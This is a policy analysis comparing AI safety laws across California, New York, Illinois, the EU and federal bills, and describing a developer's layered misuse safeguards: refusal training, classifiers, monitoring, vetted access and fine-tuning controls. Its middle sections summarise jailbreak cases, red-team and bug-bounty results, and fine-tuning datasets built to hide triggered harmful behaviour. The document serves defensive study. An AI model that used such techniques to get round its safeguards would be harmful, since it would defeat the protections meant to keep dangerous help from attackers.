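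Accounts of the law differ on how much it requires. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that companies must "identify, disclose, and mitigate risks", which sounds like a duty to have safeguards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini described a duty to disclose how companies plan to mitigate the risks, with auditors assessing compliance. The narrower description fits the template better. If it is right, a company could follow a weak plan, have an auditor confirm that it did, and still comply with the law.

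California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in early September 2026. Neither requires anyone to hire an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. A developer might still choose an assessment because, in a negligence case, a competent outsider's view that its safeguards were adequate would be useful evidence of care. An unfavourable report that the developer ignored would be strong evidence against it.

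### The European Union requires mitigation

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some developers to reduce risk. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by adversarial testing, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

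These duties began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $3 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing certain technical documents if they publish a model's weights under a free licence, along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes a very powerful model's weights has the same duty to mitigate that risk as one that hosts the model.

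"Mitigate" is about as general as "reasonable safeguards", but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign.

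The Safety and Security chapter requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. The developer must take its release strategy into account. This requirement is very close to the 2024 language about safeguards that users "cannot remove or bypass", but safeguards need only be sufficiently robust. The requirement is harder to meet for open-weight models, which are released without a host's filters and account checks.

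How robust safeguards need to be depends on how much harm the model could do without them. If a developer removes all the dangerous material it can find from the training data, and tests show that the model knows little about weapons even after determined fine-tuning, then removing its refusals might cause little harm, even if doing so is easy. If the model does have that knowledge and only its refusals prevent misuse, refusals that are easy to remove would be hard to justify. The chapter's list of possible mitigations includes filtering training data and initially limiting access to the model, including by not publishing its weights.

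Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which may include restricting the model or keeping it off the market. This resembles SB 1047's bar on release, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge them, so it has less freedom than under SB 53. Two companies could still set different limits and both comply.

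The chapter also exempts signatories from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption relies on marginal-risk reasoning, which the April 2024 bill excluded.

### Advice from American and Chinese standards bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology has written the most specific American guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). This voluntary guidance recommends that developers estimate the risk of misuse before building a model, measure it once the model exists, and deploy the model only when they have managed the risk adequately. The institute issued drafts in July 2024 and January 2025, took comments until March 2025, and had not published a final version by the end of that year.

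After the first draft, open-model developers complained that the advice suited hosted models better than theirs. The second draft added examples for them and put more weight on marginal risk, so a model that adds little risk would need fewer safeguards. The guidance still treats open release as a reason for caution because it is hard to reverse. The April 2024 bill would have made relevant guidance like this binding. Without such a law, its main legal use would be as evidence of what a careful developer knew.

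China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee and its partners released in September 2025, is advisory too. It lists two risks of open release: flaws in a published foundation model spread to models built from it, and criminals can more easily train malicious versions. The framework does not by itself oblige Chinese developers to withhold weights or to make safeguards survive fine-tuning.

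### Washington has voluntary schemes and unfinished bills

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which certain frontier developers share models with the federal government before release. Officials assess the models for risks to national security and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An assessment could prompt a developer to add safeguards, but the scheme can't require it to.

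In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and external auditors. This accord was also voluntary, and Basu (2026) described its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

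In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the main attempt at a binding federal law. Its rules for frontier models mostly follow the state laws, with fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation. It would also require large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, these auditors would judge both whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its mitigations were adequate for catastrophic risks. That would put a substantive test of safeguards into American law, though private auditors would apply it first.

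Even so, the draft relies on audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto over releases, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC*. It also calls for some cybersecurity studies focused on open-source models, which suggests that its sponsors had not decided how to handle them.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its most important provision for safeguards may be one that gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Officials would decide what those requirements cover. The bill would be another disclosure law if the requirements covered only the topics a framework must discuss, but much closer to SB 1047 if they also covered how well mitigations had to work,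 for example after fine-tuning.

Progress has been slow. One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

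### Could federal law cancel the state laws?

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law most. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but harmful overall because it would override so much state law.

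Two kinds of state law would have survived. The first was law that applies to everybody, which should include ordinary negligence, so courts could still have considered whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable. The second was law about what happens after deployment, including the distribution and use of AI systems. A duty like the one in SB 1047 would have been hard to classify, because training a model to resist misuse is part of development, while publishing its weights looks more like distribution. States might still have been able to restrict publication, but not to say how developers should make a model safe to publish.

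The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" only on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A state duty to have safeguards is arguably not on that list. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting any state law stand if it protects people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

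The administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. The three frontier laws remained in place at the end of November.

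### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | What it asks about safeguards | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Describe them publicly and follow the description | No exemption; weight security covers unreleased weights only |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nothing; they organise optional assessments and register auditors | No separate duty to have safeguards |
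| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Signed, then replaced | Required "appropriate safeguards" and barred release at unreasonable risk | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Describe them in detail and follow the description | Same approach as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Describe them, follow the description and pay for an audit | Same approach as California |
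| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Requires mitigation of systemic risks | Relief from some paperwork, but none for models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is optional | Signatories must make mitigations robust enough against fine-tuning and jailbreaks | Release strategy affects what is enough |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | Recommends them | Advice adapted to open models; stresses marginal risk |
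| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary scheme | No general duty; offers government assessment before release | No general duty |
| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act | Not enacted | Describe them; the June draft has auditors judge their adequacy | The June draft calls for studies |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Advisory | Recommends them | Names open release as a source of risk |

### What changes when the law asks for disclosure

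The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act most closely resembles the 2024 duty in SB 1047, but New York no longer uses that text. Among rules that bind developers today, Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest, especially for companies that signed the Code. Like SB 1047, the EU rules require a developer to reduce the danger and consider deliberate attacks on its safeguards, but they lack SB 1047's detailed clauses on tracing harm to a particular user.

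The American laws are easier to satisfy than the April 2024 bill or the EU Code. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model to refuse requests about weapons, and its framework commits it to testing those refusals with hostile prompts. The model passes the tests, and the company publishes the weights. Someone else then removes the refusals with an afternoon of fine-tuning. Under SB 53, the company has done what it promised. Under the April 2024 bill, it would have had to consider the model with its refusals removed, and to withhold it if the remaining risk was unreasonable. A signatory to the EU Code would have to explain why testing with prompts alone was good enough for a model that anyone could retrain.

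Disclosure laws also give companies a reason to make modest promises. The state laws hold a company largely to its own framework, so every extra commitment adds something it can be penalised for breaking. SB 1047 had some of the same effect, but it also held the developer to a standard set by law. Once the framework is public, customers, employees and journalists can press for stronger commitments, and a company that wants to look responsible may publish more than it must. This pressure will vary a good deal between companies.

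The maximum penalties have also fallen. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, excluding labour, the April 2024 bill allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that can spend $1 billion on a model.

The main legal duties now depend on a developer's revenue. SB 1047 covered developers based on the models they trained, regardless of revenue. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois start at $500 million in annual revenue, and the June federal draft would have exempted developers with $50 million or less. A company that gives its weights away may earn little from them, so it could publish an extremely capable model without having to produce a safety framework. California would still require it to publish a basic transparency report.

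Disclosure does help with one question that SB 1047 left to the courts, which is what a careful developer would have done. To decide that, a jury needs to know what other developers do, and companies must now publish some of that information. If several competitors' frameworks include testing for harmful fine-tuning, a developer that skipped such testing would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to do so. Some litigants are seeking safeguards before that standard develops. Lau and colleagues reported that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

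## How can a developer limit misuse while it keeps the weights?

The disclosure laws leave the choice of safeguards largely to the developer, and a developer that hosts its model has more options than one that publishes the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further protections around the model that users cannot switch off. Each layer sometimes fails, so developers use several at once so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next.

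On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights but different safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was at first available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. The November versions keep the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

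Anthropic took these precautions because of the model's hacking ability. The company tested whether the model could turn known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a computer do what the attacker wants. Without safeguards, the model produced a full working exploit in 88 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model the company had previously offered to everyone.

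### Training the model to refuse

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It works well against people who simply ask. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, with no other safeguards running, on harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages, and about 97 percent of the model's responses gave no help with the harm. The model refused only 0.03 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In one longer test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, as separate technical questions. The model declined the later requests because of what the user had already put together through the earlier ones.

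Refusals work much less well against a persistent attacker. Anthropic built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task and could start again whenever the model stopped it. It completed 57 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards, but only 5 percent with Fable 5. Since the two models refuse plain harmful requests at nearly the same rate, most of the difference probably comes from Fable 5's classifiers.

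### Classifiers that check each conversation

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks for dangerous content and can stop the main model from answering. Fable 5's protection against hacking uses two classifiers in sequence. The first, a small detector called a probe, screens all traffic by examining the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing a conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to the second classifier, a language model, and their combined results determine whether to block the conversation. This presumably saves computing power, because the larger classifier runs only on what the probe flags.

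To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and added variations that resembled the jailbreaks it feared most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because it considered these the main route to widespread abuse.

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Software that connects to the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has chosen to use the fallback. If the classifier blocks a harmless request, an app user therefore usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer.

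10a Labs, one of the outside testers, found that the classifiers reacted to the pattern of an operation once enough of it had appeared, not only to risky keywords. In a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Waiting for a pattern helps catch a harmful project made of innocent-looking steps, but it could also let the model do some useful work for an attacker first. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking evaluations with the classifiers running, although nobody in those evaluations was trying to evade them.

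Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry, for distillation and for work on building rival frontier models. Anthropic initially didn't tell users when the last of these intervened. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but apologised after complaints and made the interventions visible. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. Attackers can't easily learn to avoid a block they don't know about, but hiding it leaves honest users with worse answers and no explanation.

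### The safety margin

Much security work is useful to attackers and defenders alike. In July, Anthropic sorted it into four categories for its classifiers:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which help attackers far more than defenders
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a client pays experts to break into its systems
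- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other widely available models can also find
- benign uses, such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs

Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to block everything in the first two categories. The company also had it block a large share of the low-risk requests and accepted that this would stop some benign ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this deliberate excess a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

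At launch the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Because attackers are rare, nearly all the people affected are innocent. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly stopping 4 percent of the rest. It would interrupt about 40,000 harmless sessions, or roughly 400 for every malicious one it stopped. Those interruptions are part of the burden of the precaution in Learned Hand's formula.

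The burden was heaviest in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. The company said a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. After launch it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

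Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that let the public model search for software flaws, though still not write exploits for them. The false alarms had begun to cost Anthropic business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a firm that routes requests between AI models said that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

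These improvements also matter for the legal standard. If the narrower classifiers protect as well as the old ones, as Anthropic says, the burden of using classifiers fell sharply within three months, and other hosts will find it harder to argue that classifiers are too disruptive to be reasonable.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The safety margin also affects how much harm a jailbreak does. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifiers but reaches only the safety margin or ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak allows a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker can move from one stage of an attack to the next without starting again. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and says it is probably impossible to make any model completely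 resistant.

The first serious dispute over these distinctions came within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government then restricted access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it until 1 July. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. It said that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

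CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in late June that the exact severity remained contested. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the outputs in the report, but weaker evidence about what else a more determined user might have produced with the same technique. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and admitted that it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also rejected a hacker's separate jailbreak claim soon after launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

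### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Developers and governments had no common way to settle such arguments. At the end of June, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
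- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that the company had turned these into a draft scale within days. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scorer adds up the marks for the four criteria and converts the total into a level. Judges may raise that level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example when there is no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

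Anthropic illustrated the capability criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale therefore measures marginal risk, which the April 2024 version of SB 1047 did not.

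Some of the scoring is questionable. A technique gets no marks for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, so a leak could suddenly raise its rating. The scale also doesn't specify who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Gleave reports that the developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would give outsiders a stronger basis for arguing about severity, but a developer could still reject their score.

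By September, Anthropic was using similar language to report its own results, saying it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. If "critical" refers to the top level of the scale, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below. In June the company had made the more specific claim that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

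### How much effort it takes to get through

Independent testers have usually broken hosted models' safeguards, but doing so has become harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. For one model, an expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, experts had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours.

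Progress was uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and even well-defended models often had much weaker defenses outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that protection depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into it. That supports the legal approach of comparing developers with one another, since a poorly protected model is usually the result of its developer's choices.

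Anthropic's system card reports several outside tests of the hacking safeguards it built for Fable 5:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | A jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two further days | Some malicious multi-step work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one simpler task; none universal |
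| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | An exploit for a Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |

The institute's result deserves the most weight, although it was interim and the institute warned against using the hours to compare Fable 5 with other models. Its testers combined manual and automated attacks, and were still making progress when the model was released. Participants in the bug bounties could not automate attacks through direct access to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, limits that a real attacker might not face. Participants in the public bounty and most of the smaller testers also attacked Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5.

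Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards against biological and similar weapons used the standard of robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model, and the company never promised to stop every attempt. It expected Fable 5's hacking classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The aim was to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough for the company to notice and stop them before anyone used them widely. A literal duty to "prevent" an individual from being able to cause harm would require more than any of these systems has achieved, so a hosted model could satisfy the April 2024 wording only if "reasonable safeguards" allowed for some successful attacks.

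### Monitoring, stored data and account bans

A safeguard that holds for a few days is useful only if the host notices the attack in that time. Classifiers work during a conversation, while monitoring happens afterwards. Staff and automated systems search past traffic for patterns that don't show up in any single conversation, such as one person spreading an attack over many requests.

This requires the host to keep the data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, even when they used the model through another company's cloud. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. The records could also help investigators trace harm to a user, which was a goal of the April 2024 bill, but 30 days is short for that purpose. Someone planning a biological attack might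 need months, and by then most of the relevant conversations would have been deleted.

Many businesses don't want a supplier to hold their data. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement, developed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data on cloud systems the customer controls. Automated checks continue, but by default the customer does any human review. This should work well when an employee misuses the model or a thief takes over an account, but it seems weaker against misuse by the customer itself. Until the replacement was ready, Anthropic gave up part of this layer by letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention.

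Once a host has identified an abuser, it can close the account. A ban does little alone if the person can open another account in minutes, but it makes the other safeguards harder to defeat. Entrants in the public bounty needed about 50,000 attempts for each success. An attacker who risked losing an account after every few blocked requests would need a very large number of accounts to make that many attempts. A banned user can also move to a competitor, which is one reason for developers to share what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has set up a system for exchanging information about threats.

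### Identity checks and vetted access

In cybersecurity, a legitimate test and a crime often differ only in who is doing the work and whether the system's owner agreed to it, and a classifier can't establish either from the text of a request. Under vetted access, the developer checks the person or organisation first and relaxes the safeguards for those who pass.

Anthropic relaxes its safeguards for approved users one subject at a time. Under its plan for biologists, approved researchers get the model without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the hacking safeguards still in place. By September it had two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, and it expanded both in November. It had also enrolled the first biologists by September, in partnership with the US government. The schemes make a wide safety margin easier to justify, because professionals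 whose requests the public model blocks can apply to them.

Vetting is slow and favours organisations that are easy to check. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain organisations in the United States, so capable defenders elsewhere had to wait. An approved organisation can also employ a dishonest person or have its passwords stolen. Checking millions of ordinary users is even harder. When the June restrictions barred foreign nationals from using the models, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

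### Protecting the weights from theft

Most of these layers depend on the developer keeping the weights secure. A thief who copied them would be in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Theft would be especially serious for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they share the same weights, and the public version's safeguards would not restrict someone who had a copy.

Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its system card. It believed that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models already on the market. The April 2024 bill would have required protection against theft by well-resourced attackers, but by its own account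 Anthropic could not be confident of stopping the strongest of them.

### Harmful derivatives from a fine-tuning service

A customer can sometimes produce a harmful derivative without holding the weights. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the host trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy on the host's servers. A company might do this to teach a model its house style, but someone else might do it to weaken the model's refusals.

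The host can begin by screening the uploaded examples, which easily catches crude attacks. If 200 of 10,000 examples are openly harmful, a screen that misses one in 20 will still find 190 of them, and the host can reject the whole upload. Attacks are harder to catch when the screen has little or nothing to find. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people constructed training data that passed a host's checks and still produced harmful behaviour. Some datasets hid the behaviour by making it appear only in particular circumstances, and others mixed a small amount of harmful material into ordinary data.

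The same review cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data made a model's safeguards less stable, so even honest customers can weaken them unintentionally. Screening the content of the examples can miss this risk, because it comes from their combined effect on the weights, which nobody can reliably predict by reading them.

A host can also intervene during the training itself. One method adds examples of good refusals to the customer's data. Another changes what the training tries to minimise, from the customer's error alone to

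customer's error + λ × safety error

where the safety error measures how badly the model handles a set of dangerous requests, and λ (lambda) sets how much that counts. With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. A high value protects the refusals better but may leave the model worse at the customer's task. If the safeguards weaken anyway, the host can try to repair them afterwards with more safety training. Hossain and colleagues point out that these methods require central control over the fine-tuning, so a developer that has published its weights can't impose them on people who download the model.

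The host can also test the tuned copy before the customer can use it. It can give the original model and the tuned copy the same dangerous requests, and withhold the tuned copy if that copy refuses far fewer of them. This catches accidental damage as well as clumsy attacks. It may miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a signal known to the customer, because the testers would have to guess it.

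For that reason, the classifiers need to stay in place when the customer uses the tuned copy. A classifier that checks requests and answers can still block dangerous ones after the model has lost its refusals, even if the training data looked harmless. Probes may be less dependable because they read the model's internal activations, which fine-tuning can change. Anthropic had to train a separate probe to put Fable-style safeguards on Opus 4.8. A careful host would presumably check that its probes still worked on each tuned copy.

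Even with these measures, fine-tuning adds risk. The UK AI Security Institute warned that fine-tuning access can create further weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate. Classifiers built for one subject, such as biology, don't protect against misuse in others. The host keeps the tuned model, so it can monitor how the model is used and delete it. It can also restrict fine-tuning of its most dangerous models to vetted customers, or not offer fine-tuning for those models.

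### Distillation

In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of requests, collects the answers, and trains a second model to imitate them. This gives them control of a model with some of the original's abilities, even though the original weights never leave the host's servers. Whether or not the law would treat the second model as a derivative, it is a safety problem because it comes without the original's classifiers, and its maker may release it without adequate ones.

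Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. A single request made for distillation can look like any other, since a mathematics question reads the same whether or not its answer will become training data. Detection therefore depends on patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic says that large operations have used thousands of fake accounts, so storing traffic and checking new accounts are useful against distillation as well as other misuse.

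Fable 5 had a classifier for detecting distillation from the start. Opus 4.8 answered the requests it flagged, so anyone trying to copy Fable 5 collected answers from a weaker model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also limited how new accounts could edit earlier parts of a conversation, which blocked a well-known way of extracting the model's reasoning. Anthropic had not yet applied the limit to existing accounts because it would have broken some customers' software.

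The misuse classifiers probably help here too. If they send dangerous biology questions to a weaker model, a copier can't collect Fable 5's answers to them. General programming skill is much harder to hold back, because most customers pay for it, and a model that learns to program well may also become better at hacking.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had already identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It worried that copying Fable 5 could indirectly spread abilities close to those of the best models. Its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but terms alone are unlikely to stop someone who copies the model through fake accounts.

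Distillation also affects how long a host's safeguards give defenders to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but criminals can't yet get it cheaply from a poorly protected model. During that time, software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare. Blocking distillation could make the buffer considerably longer if other developers catch up mainly by copying the leading models, but even very good detection of distillation would add little time if they would reach the same abilities almost as quickly through their own research.

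## What can a shutdown reach?

If an attacker gets past every other safeguard, a host can still turn the model off. SB 1047 required developers, before training began, to build the capability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Publishers of open weights worried about how many copies a full shutdown had to stop, and the drafters rewrote the definition three times between April and August 2024.

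### Whose copies counted

The California Legislature's April text defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of a model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The definition covered machines "remotely provided by agreement", so a developer could not avoid the duty by running its model on rented servers.

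The phrase "a person" was the problem. It presumably referred to the developer, which owed the duty, but the bill defined a person as almost any individual, company or group. Under that definition, the wording covered even a copy on a stranger's laptop, which no developer that had published its weights could have promised to stop.

The next definition named the original developer and the operators of large computing clusters. It also excluded models that people had obtained under a standard public licence, though the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this definition with a short list: the training of a covered model, the model itself, and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Under the committee's draft, stopping "any" of these counted as a full shutdown,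 so a developer could arguably have met this definition by pausing training while leaving the finished model running. The California Legislature's August text changed "any" to "all" and applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the model as well as its derivatives.

The August text did not define control. The *Section-By-Section Summary* took the natural view that a developer does not control copies other people use after it releases the weights, and so has no duty to shut them down. The duty was less clear for a copy run by a cloud partner. If the partner's contract let it keep selling access for another year, the developer might not have had enough control to shut that copy down. The duty would therefore have depended partly on the contracts a developer signed.

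### The kill switch that downloads would not contain

The Chamber of Commerce had also complained that developers would have to build the shutdown capability into their models, making the models hard to publish. The committee answered that its amendments let developers put the capability in the hardware used to train or run a model. It wrote that people who download models could "rest easy" because their copies would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

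That was a fair account of the amended bill, and such a switch would have been very hard to build anyway. Weights do nothing until a separate program loads them. A developer can put an off switch in its own program, but anyone who has the weights can load them with a program that has no switch.

The narrower definition left in place the bar on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### Shutting down safely, and deleting

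Shutting down a widely used model can itself do damage. A water company that relies on a model to detect pump faults, for example, could suddenly lose that protection. The August text therefore required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause gave infrastructure companies no right to keep a dangerous model. It would mostly have encouraged developers to plan ahead, for example by warning these customers or having a weaker model ready to take over.

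The April text also expressly allowed a judge to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights. The August text mentioned neither, but its list of remedies, which included penalties, damages and injunctions, ended with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could probably still have ordered deletion under those words, but a developer would have had more room to argue that the order went too far.

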